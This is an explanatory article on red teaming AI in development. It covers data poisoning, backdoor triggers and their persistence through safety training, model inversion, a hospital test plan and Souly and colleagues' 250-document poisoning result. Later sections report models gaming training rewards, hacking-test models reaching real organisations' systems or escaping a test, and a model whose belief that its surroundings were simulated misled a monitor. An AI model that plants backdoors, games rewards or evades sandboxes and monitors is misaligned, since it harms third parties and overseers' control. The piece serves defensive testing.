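# Red teaming AI during development: testing for data poisoning and model inversion

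## What red teaming is and which attacks matter during development

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission and under agreed rules, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The red team is the people who do this and the tools they use. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can pick up weaknesses while its developer is still collecting data and training the model, well before the testing of finished chatbots that people often associate with red teaming. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data the model learns from. In model inversion, an outsider uses what the model has absorbed about its training data to work backwards from the model to that data.

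### From war games to computers

The idea of red teaming came from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in the name to that game, while *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Cold War, when American forces assigned some of their own members to play the Soviet side. The phrase seems to be American, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's first formal use of it to as early as the 1960s.

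Computer security soon adopted the practice. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams in the 1980s, but the Air Force was using them a decade earlier. Between March 1972 and June 1973, one of its groups tried to break into Multics, an operating system that the Air Force hoped to use for secret and top-secret work on the same machine, and succeeded. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use at several levels of classification. They also warned that a "tiger team" of experts can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none, which is still true of every red team.

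The group also planted a trap door, a hidden change to the system's code that did nothing until a caller supplied a particular 72-bit key. A random guess would match the key about once in 4.7 × 10²¹ tries, so no ordinary user would trigger it by accident. They also described a trap door in the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) that would reinsert itself whenever the maintenance staff rebuilt the system. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) rated this demonstration of subversion considerably more important than any single flaw they had found. A backdoor in a neural network works in much the same way, with a picture or a phrase in place of the key.

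Ordinary testing would have missed the trap door, because it checks whether a system meets its specification, and Multics still did its normal work with the trap door installed. A red team asks what an opponent could make the system do, including things that nobody thought to specify. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines AI red teaming along these lines, as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws, including unforeseen behaviour.

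*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red-team exercises for AI nearly five years before ChatGPT made the phrase common. The term's meaning has since shifted towards provoking a model into hateful or false replies, as more than 2,000 volunteers did at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues still call the term "fuzzy". Some security specialists dislike the shift. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older security practice and should also cover a system's non-AI components. Majumdar and colleagues object to the timing. They argue that red teaming should question a plan from its first day, and that attacking something already built misses the point. Data poisoning gives their objection some force, because the poisoned data has already affected the model by the time it is finished.

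### How a model learns, and when

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, plus a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. The developer gathers training data (for a spam filter, old emails marked "spam" or "not spam") and runs an algorithm that nudges the parameters, over and over, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the right ones. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

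L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is one example, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss on that example. Poisoning and privacy attacks both exploit the dependence of θ on the training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). A poisoning attacker changes some of the pairs in order to change θ, while a privacy attacker with access to θ can try to learn about the pairs that shaped it. Inference is the later use of the finished model on new inputs.

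Large language models are usually trained in at least two rounds. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, a developer, possibly at a different company, trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text to suit it to a task or a style of answering. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training. Developers scrape the web to get that much text, which is more than any staff could read, so anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of adding text to the training data.

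Training fills only part of a system's life. Majumdar and colleagues divide the whole development life cycle into seven stages:

- Inception: stakeholders propose an AI system for some problem and settle what it must never do.
- Design: engineers choose the architecture, the components and the means of oversight.
- Data: the team collects, stores and vets the material that the model will learn from.
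- Development: engineers train or fine-tune the model and connect it to other software.
- Deployment: the system goes into real use.
- Maintenance: the operator watches for decline and decides when to retrain.
- Retirement: the operator shuts the system down, moves its users elsewhere and disposes of the data.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can access and what the attacker knows. Their timeline has two stages rather than seven. The training stage roughly covers data and development, and the deployment stage covers everything after release.

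An attacker may want to make the system useless (an availability breakdown), make it give answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) or learn something private (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on outputs. Attackers' capabilities range from controlling training data, source code or parameters to only being able to send the model queries. In poisoning, an attacker can often contribute examples but not choose their labels, because someone else does the labelling. The attack must then be "clean-label", meaning that the poisoned example has to work under whatever label it gets.

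| Attack | When the attacker acts | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training | Availability | Control of some training data |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of the parameters |
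| Model inversion | Deployment | Privacy | Queries, sometimes the parameters |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Training data extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries to a generative model |

The privacy attacks belong to the deployment stage because outsiders first get access to the model then. But the leak comes from training, so the developer's own red team can run the same attacks as soon as training ends.

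The taxonomy also covers evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a language model processes. Both work even when the training data is clean.

### Attacks on what the model learns

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Availability poisoning makes the model worse for all users. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack that used spam messages stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them began to flag legitimate messages. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because accuracy drops broadly and routine performance checks detect the drop.

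Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs without changing its other answers. Something close to this happened to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to get it misclassified.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, dates from 2017. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, so a backdoored entry system could open an office door to any stranger wearing the right glasses.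 The attacker has to alter the training data first and later add the trigger to the input. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. They need this separate figure because a backdoored model can perform well on clean inputs and so pass an accuracy test that would expose availability poisoning.

In model poisoning, an attacker changes the model's parameters directly instead of tampering with its training data. A small firm that downloads a free pretrained model is trusting that nobody has done this. It can also happen in federated learning, where many devices, such as phones, train a shared model together and send in only their updates. A compromised phone can send a malicious update. Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in pretrained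 models can persist through a user's fine-tuning and even through additional safety training, much as the Multics compiler trap door would have survived a rebuild.

It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside the laboratory. The NIST taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process, and it documents only a handful of cases. Besides VirusTotal, it cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to mislead by sending millions of emails. All three systems kept learning from the public after release, which made them more exposed than a model trained once and then frozen.

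Attackers can still reach a frozen model through its training data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content at modest cost. The short list of known cases is also weak evidence of safety on its own, because it would probably be short even if well-made backdoors were going unnoticed.

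### Attacks on what the model gives away

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The simplest version of the attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the examples it includes, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was one of them. The attacker guesses "member" whenever ℓ(θ; x, y) < τ, where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples.

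Training data extraction means getting a generative model to output passages or images it was trained on. An attacker might type the opening words of a text about somebody and let a language model finish it, which sometimes reveals a real email address or phone number. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence. Attackers who already know more can generally extract more.

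Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct inputs that reveal what its private training data looked like. In the classic form, the attacker searches for an input that a classifier assigns with high confidence to a chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack as data reconstruction, but they say that it recovers class representatives, which are images similar in meaning to those in the training set, and that it cannot directly reconstruct the training data itself. The harm a representative does depends on what the classes are. If the class is "dog", the attacker gets a doglike image, which is harmless. In a face recognition system, each class is a person, so a representative is a likeness of that person, even if no such photograph was in the training data.

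Other attacks do recover actual records from classifiers, but they require more knowledge or access. One assumes the attacker knows every training example except the one they want to recover. Another uses the network's parameters.

Many authors use "model inversion" for all of these, and for extraction from language models. A claim that a model resists inversion can therefore mean that nobody obtained a recognisable face, or that nobody obtained an original record. A model could easily pass one of those tests and fail the other.

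### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model's parameters and, under NIST's broad definition, of the rest of the machine-learning system, including its training data. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Label-only access is the most restricted form of black-box access. A photo classifier, for example, returns "cat" instead of "cat, 93 per cent; fox, 5 per cent". Each answer reveals less, but researchers have built membership inference attacks that need only labels.

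A developer can give its own red team white-box access, while most outsiders start with black-box access. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call black-box attacks the most practical, and they justify white-box testing as a way to learn what a worst-case adversary could do. So a white-box attack that works in the laboratory does not show that an outsider could repeat it through a website. But outsiders can also get the model's parameters if the company publishes them. Even without the parameters, an attacker can use model extraction, which infers a model's workings from its answers to many queries, to build a substitute that behaves much like the original.

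A worst-case adversary would also know which defences are in place. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence it faces, and defences have a poor record against such attacks. In work on evasion that Vassilev and colleagues cite, one group of researchers designed adaptive attacks that got past 13 existing defences. They urged others to test new defences the same way, since well-known attacks were not designed to beat the particular defence being tested.

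## How adversarial testing is organised from design to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues point out that AI failures can begin with decisions made long before anyone writes code. They therefore assign the red team work at each of the seven stages, from inception to retirement.

They split that work into two levels. System-level red teaming, which they call "macro-level", runs through all seven stages and covers everything around the model, including the data pipeline, the other software, the users and the organisation in charge. Model-level or "micro-level" red teaming attacks the model itself to find its limits and the unusual inputs that make it misbehave. Findings at each level should guide work at the other. If the system-level team learns that a model will train on pictures from outside contributors, the model-level testers know to try poisoned pictures. If the poison works, the system-level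 team must reconsider who may contribute.

### The seven stages

Majumdar and colleagues mostly offer questions to ask at each stage. The access a team needs and the people who must act on its findings depend on the question.

At inception, no system exists yet, so the red team examines the plan. It reads the proposal and talks to the people behind it to find out whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, and how an adversary might misuse the result. It then gives the project's sponsor a list of outcomes that the system must never produce, while the sponsor can still change or drop the project.

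During design, the team works from architecture diagrams and draft specifications. It looks for places where someone could corrupt or intercept data moving through the system, and checks whether the engineers have planned for monitoring and human control or mean to add them later. It also considers some privacy questions, such as whether a classifier will return confidence scores or only labels. The team gives the architects a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how, and why.

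At the data stage, the team examines how the data arrived, who can change it and whether the developer can trace each item to its source. The team needs read access to the data and logs. It should also have an account like an outside contributor's, to test what such a person could add undetected. Majumdar and colleagues add a privacy check, because techniques for re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data keep improving. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) suggest starting from an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the datasets, model versions, settings and software libraries that a system depends on. The data engineers act on the results by closing accounts or removing sources that nobody can vouch for.

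Model-level testing can begin during development, once a model exists. The team can measure whether planting poisoned data changes the model's behaviour and whether an attacker could recover private data from it. For worst-case tests, the team needs white-box access and a copy of the training pipeline. It also examines third-party code and the points where the model connects to other software. The team gives the machine-learning engineers each successful attack in a form they can reproduce, and fixing the flaw may require retraining the model. Few people have the skills for all of this. Under NVIDIA's framework, a company can assign conventional software flaws to its security staff and model attacks, including inversion and poisoning, to machine-learning researchers. NVIDIA's own red team prefers to put both kinds of specialist on the same or neighbouring teams.

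For deployment, the team tests how the model file reaches the live service and what happens when an update fails halfway. The team needs a realistic copy of the service and the limited view an ordinary outsider would have. The operations staff act on its findings. Majumdar and colleagues want the team to examine the deployment infrastructure during inception and development as well.

During maintenance, the team tests the alarms. Staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. Many organisations also track basic technical figures but miss a slow decline in the quality of the model's answers. The team needs permission to stage a fault and see who notices. The operator acts on the result, and any decision to retrain the model means returning to the questions from the data stage.

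When a system is being retired, the team checks for leftover material, such as training data in old backups, and for other systems that still depend on it. The team needs a full list of storage locations, and whoever is responsible for records and privacy has to act on what it finds. The list should include the model file, which may still contain traces of the training data after the dataset is deleted.

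### How a finding travels

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free security advice, describes a general eight-step procedure in its guide *AI security testing*. Testers set objectives, study the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risk, see to the repairs and test again.

The threat model comes first because it determines which attacks are worth trying. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes the one that Microsoft's AI red team uses. It records the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who causes harm by accident. The team starts from the impact and works backwards to the routes that could lead to it, which keeps the team from spending weeks on an ingenious attack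 with no serious consequence.

The test plan comes next. It sets the rules of engagement, meaning what the testers may and may not touch, and the depth of testing. Harguess and Ward distinguish three depths. A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration test exploits the weaknesses of a few chosen components, usually on a copy of the system, to see what damage is possible. A full red team engagement imitates a real attacker from reconnaissance to the final goal. A scan that finds an odd cluster of training images is a vulnerability assessment, and a test that trains a model on such images is a penetration test.

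The testers then run the attack, preferably many times. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so OWASP asks for success rates instead of a single pass or fail. A run of failures still leaves some doubt. If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the highest success rate p that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

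After 300 failed attempts in a row, an attack's true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, which is enough for a patient attacker. This estimate also covers only the attack that the testers tried. OWASP wants the report to list whatever was not tested, and treats those gaps as findings.

Rating a finding's severity takes judgment. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who record the input and output, the type of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and sometimes their reasons for that rating. OpenAI's staff must then work out whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do, and that decision can delay a finding for a long time. OWASP's guide, in its procedure for prompt injection, weighs severity against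 likelihood but warns testers not to dismiss a rare outcome with grave consequences.

Red teams often don't fix the problems they find. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. In one case, the red team found an outdated video component in a Microsoft AI service that might have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a crafted video file. The service's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment so that a similar flaw would do less harm. Poisoning can be harder to repair than an outdated component, because removing what a model has learned may require a new training run.

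After the repair, the testers run the original attack again and then vary it, since a fix may block only the version they reported. The fix may also cause a new problem. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". OpenAI turns some findings into automatic tests that it can repeat cheaply. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red team's and checked whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely.

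Majumdar and colleagues warn that without tracking, repairs and checks on the repairs, red teaming is done only for show. Ahmad and colleagues write that it also needs thresholds set from outside and accountability for the risks it uncovers. The red team can report that an attack works 4 per cent of the time, but it usually has no authority to delay a release, so a named person with that authority needs to decide whether to proceed after testing.

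### Which changes call for a new test

OWASP advises testers to rerun their attacks regularly, and at least before deployment. Harguess and Ward call for vulnerability assessments when the model or data pipeline is updated. Repeating every test after every small change would be too expensive for most developers, so it helps to choose tests based on what the change affects.

New training data can introduce new poisoned examples and private records. The developer needs to review the data sources again and, once the model has trained on the data, repeat the poisoning and privacy tests. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the developer can no longer rely on results from the earlier version.

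Connecting a language model to a new tool, such as email or a patient database, does not change the model's parameters, so there is little reason to repeat an inversion test. But a backdoor that could once only make the model write a bad sentence might now make it send a message or alter a record. The team therefore has to redo the severity rating and test the new connection. If the tool brings in outside text, attackers also gain a new route for prompt injection.

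A change in access to a model is easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. If a company starts returning confidence scores with its classifier's labels, or publishes the parameters, a privacy test that assumed attackers could see only the labels no longer covers everything they can do.

### A hospital example

A hypothetical hospital has 60,000 chest X-rays, some of them from two partner clinics. It uses them to train an image classifier that sorts new X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". It also fine-tunes a downloaded language model on 20,000 discharge letters so that the model can draft new ones. At each stage, the hospital's red team writes down a scenario, a measure and a stopping rule. The stopping rule is a result, fixed in advance, that halts the work until someone deals with the cause.

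| Stage | Scenario | Measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | The classifier labels a collapsed lung "routine" and treatment comes too late | Whether clinicians agree on a list of forbidden outcomes | No funding until the medical director signs the list |
| Design | Someone with a stolen login sends the classifier thousands of queries | Detail in each answer, and queries allowed per hour | No building while answers contain scores that clinicians do not need |
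| Data | Someone uses a partner clinic's account to upload mislabelled X-rays | Share of planted bad images that get past the reviewers | No training if more than 5 per cent get through |
| Development: classifier | A small mark on an X-ray turns "urgent" into "routine" | Rise in missed urgent cases when the mark is present | No release if the rise exceeds 2 percentage points |
| Development: language model | A user coaxes a former patient's details out of the letter-writing model | Number of 20 invented patient records that testers can recover | Discard the version if testers recover even one |
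| Deployment | An intruder swaps the approved model file for another | Altered files that a test server accepts in 20 attempts | No launch if the server accepts any |
| Maintenance | Accuracy falls at one clinic after retraining | Hours until staff notice a staged fault | Return to the previous model if it takes more than 24 |
| Retirement | An old backup still holds letters or a copy of the model | Copies that a search of all storage turns up | Keep the project open until every copy has a deletion date |

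The example of the marked X-rays shows how a finding would move through the hospital. The testers add 80 marked, mislabelled X-rays to a copy of the training data and train a throwaway classifier on it. They then test the classifier on 400 urgent X-rays that were not in the training data. It misses 12 of them (3 per cent) without the mark and 312 (78 per cent) with it. The second figure is far beyond the limit, so the team rates the problem as severe.

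The engineers first blank out the corners of every image, because the testers put the mark there. The next test seems to go well, but the misses return when the testers move the mark to the middle of the picture, which can't be blanked out. The second repair, which is more expensive, is to have another radiologist check every label that comes from a partner clinic. The testers upload their 80 images through a clinic's account, and the radiologist catches 77. A new throwaway classifier, trained with the remaining three, misses 13 of the 400 marked X-rays, only one more than without the mark.

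The result meets both limits but leaves two gaps. If the reviewer misses 3 of every 80 bad images, an attacker could get 80 through by uploading about 2,100, so the hospital also needs an alarm for unusual numbers of uploads. Rechecking the labels would not stop clean-label poisoning. If the team has no time to test for that, its report should say so, and the medical director should read that statement before approving the release.

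The classifier needs less work on model inversion, because a typical "urgent" image is a generic picture of a sick chest that identifies nobody. The team does most of its privacy testing on the discharge letters, which contain names and diagnoses. It uses the invented patients in the table as canaries, which are unique, harmless records that testers plant in training data to measure whether a model has memorised them.

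### What companies actually document

Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's red teaming campaigns in four steps: OpenAI chooses outside testers to suit its goals, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them access and instructions, and turns the results into evaluations. They list four kinds of access, all to a model that already exists. The earliest is to a snapshot without safety measures, which can inform the first rounds of post-training, the training that makes a model more useful and safer. The latest is to the product after release. Some of this testing therefore happens before training ends, but all of it happens after the model has been trained on its pretraining data.

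OpenAI has practical reasons for waiting to test a model. Early snapshots are awkward to use, often lack abilities the model will later have, and may have faults that later safety work removes. These reasons make sense when testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice, but they are weaker for poisoning, because backdoors can survive safety training and testers can inspect the dataset from the start.

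Microsoft's record is similar. By October 2024 its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide these products into models, typically running on a cloud service, and systems built around models. None of their five case studies deals with poisoned training data or model inversion. However, the rounds of attack and repair on Phi-3 fed into its safety training, so Microsoft does some red teaming before a model is final.

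Microsoft has since brought in more outsiders. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance on 27 July. Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, including $25,000 to a group at NYU (2026), and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests. The alliance widens the range of languages and expertise available, and some of the laboratories study how attackers can manipulate models. But the announcement does not commit Microsoft to letting outsiders examine training data or join a project at an earlier stage.

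OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The seven stages of Majumdar and colleagues cover the life of a system, so a team could in principle go through all eight phases at each stage. However, the middle phases best suit a running target. The security company NeuralTrust's example of reconnaissance is working out which family of models powers a system, which the system's own developers would already know. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, divides its advice on timing into before and after release, which puts everything from the first idea to the final check under one heading.

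Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one exception. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checks the exercises it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In February 2026 its staff noticed a model gaming those rewards and rolled back three days of training. In April they froze changes to the exercises for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for various faults, and required each repaired exercise to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. The faults were accidental rather than sabotage, but the rollback worked like a stopping rule and the new reviews were repeat tests after a change.

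On this evidence, most documented red teaming is still done on finished or nearly finished models. Actual practice may differ, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft breaks down its hours by development stage, and a company may check its data under another name, such as quality control. The evidence does not show whether a shift towards earlier testing would be worthwhile.

### Why tests need isolation

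Red teams deliberately produce dangerous material. A poisoning test leaves behind a corrupted dataset and a model with a backdoor, and a successful privacy test leaves behind someone's private information. Harguess and Ward therefore advise testers to work on a copy of the system. The copy gives no protection if it has a connection to the original, or to the outside world, that the testers do not know about.

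Anthropic ran into this problem in a different kind of test. To measure how well its models can hack, it has them try to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It runs these tests without the public versions' safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do, which makes the boundary of the practice network especially important.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, that were not isolated from the internet. Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected, and models reached the real systems of three organisations. Neither company noticed the open connection until late July, when Anthropic searched the records of 141,006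 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic later concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, there were few other safeguards. Checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Monitoring the logs live would also have helped, because the seven runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It eventually widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

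The prompts made things worse because they did not define which systems the models could attack, and they described the environment instead of setting a limit. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a configuration error gives the model internet access.

Its other new rules require tests to run by default in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone confirms this before every evaluation. Testers first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also check that the exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. During the run, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network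 traffic, and ends the exercise if it goes out of bounds.

No single safeguard is enough. Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail, as when OpenAI's models got out of their test through a previously unknown software flaw. Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed one of the four incidents because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. In July Anthropic called the incidents mostly operational failures. By September it also blamed the models for ignoring evidence that the systems were real and for acting recklessly, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

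The hospital's tests don't need hacking models, but they need the same precautions. The 80 poisoned X-rays should be kept on a network with no route to the live image archive, and the account used for testing should be able to read a copy of the data but not write to the original. Before each test, someone should try to write a harmless file to the archive and confirm that the attempt fails. The throwaway classifiers need a deletion date and names that nobody could confuse with the approved model's.

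## Testing for data poisoning by planting harmless poison

The hospital's trial with 80 marked X-rays was a small example of a controlled poisoning test. Such a test has to establish whether the data pipeline lets poison in and how much poison it takes to change the model's behaviour, which require separate experiments. A developer needs both results to judge the risk, because a model that a few hundred documents could corrupt is still safe if nobody can get those documents past the checks.

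### Running the test

The team starts by deciding who the attacker is and which data that person could change. At the hospital, a clerk at a partner clinic can add discharge letters to the training set but can't edit other clinics' letters or change the training code. The tester who plays the clerk gets only the same account, because a test with unrestricted access to the dataset would measure a different and less likely threat.

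Next, the team picks a stand-in for the harmful behaviour. It should do no damage, almost never happen by accident and be easy to count. The hospital might teach its letter-writing model to switch from English to German whenever a letter mentions a ward that doesn't exist. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used the same switch in some of its experiments, because it is easy to measure objectively and more capable models don't automatically score higher. The behaviour must also be measurable at the training stage being tested. Compliance with harmful requests is a poor choice during pretraining, when a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not.

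The team then writes the poisoned letters and submits them to an isolated copy of the data by the clerk's usual route. It keeps a private list of them, because a visible label would make them detectable. The hospital's normal checks run on the whole batch. If 30 of 100 poisoned letters pass, the inclusion rate is 30 per cent.

Good checks may leave too little poison to measure tolerance, so the team bypasses them and places a known number of poisoned letters directly in the copy, say 50, 100 and 200 in separate runs. It also trains a clean model with the same architecture, settings and ordinary data. Chance affects every training run, so a careful team repeats each one with a different random seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices.

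*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses a checklist to compare published attacks, which a red team could also use to record its own tests. The checklist covers how much of the data the attacker poisoned, whether people or software could detect the poison, whether the effect survived further training, and how well the model did its normal job with and without the poison.

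### Scoring the result

Souly and colleagues score a language-switching backdoor with three rates:

- Attack success rate: the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model switches language.
- Clean accuracy: the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy: the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different signal on which it does not switch.

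Suppose the hospital tests its poisoned and clean models on 500 inputs of each kind. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Poisoned model switches to German | Clean model switches to German | Score of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the invented ward | 460 of 500 | 2 of 500 | Attack success rate 92% |
| Mentions no unusual ward | 1 of 500 | 1 of 500 | Clean accuracy 99.8% |
| Mentions a ward with a similar name | 60 of 500 | 2 of 500 | Near-trigger accuracy 88% |

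The clean model switches on 0.4 per cent of the triggered inputs, so the poison accounts for 91.6 percentage points of the attack's success. Higher is better for the attacker on all three scores. The 88 per cent helps the hospital, because someone who mistypes a ward name might set off the backdoor and report it.

Clean accuracy in this sense only shows that the planted behaviour stays hidden. It doesn't show that the letters are any good, so the team still needs its ordinary quality tests. (In work on image classifiers, "clean accuracy" usually means the share of normal images that the model labels correctly.)

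### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues ran the largest pretraining test of this kind as of October 2025. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb called "Chinchilla-optimal". They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

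The planted behaviour was a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To score the models, the researchers let them continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

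perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the next token was, on average, about as hard to guess as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and the researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

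With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the increase in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. The larger models had seen far more clean text, but this made little difference:

- 250 documents × about 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

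For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the data, a share about 20 times as large. The backdoors also became effective at similar points in training, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

The researchers checked this with the language-switching backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a checkpoint saved halfway through and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Again, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen predicted success much better than the share did. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch (the group of examples used for a single parameter update) made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

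### Fine-tuning and further clean training

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when they came with a trigger. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

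Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A red team that tests one set of training settings and then uses another can't assume the result still holds.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors at unpredictable speeds. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. Even among versions that started near 100 per cent, how fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Near-trigger accuracy, which poisoning had lowered in some runs, recovered quickly. A backdoor planted early can therefore become harder to find by accident while it still works.

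Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour worked much better. When the researchers taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the poison's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30 per cent. This case favoured the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

### Why a fixed count changes the threat

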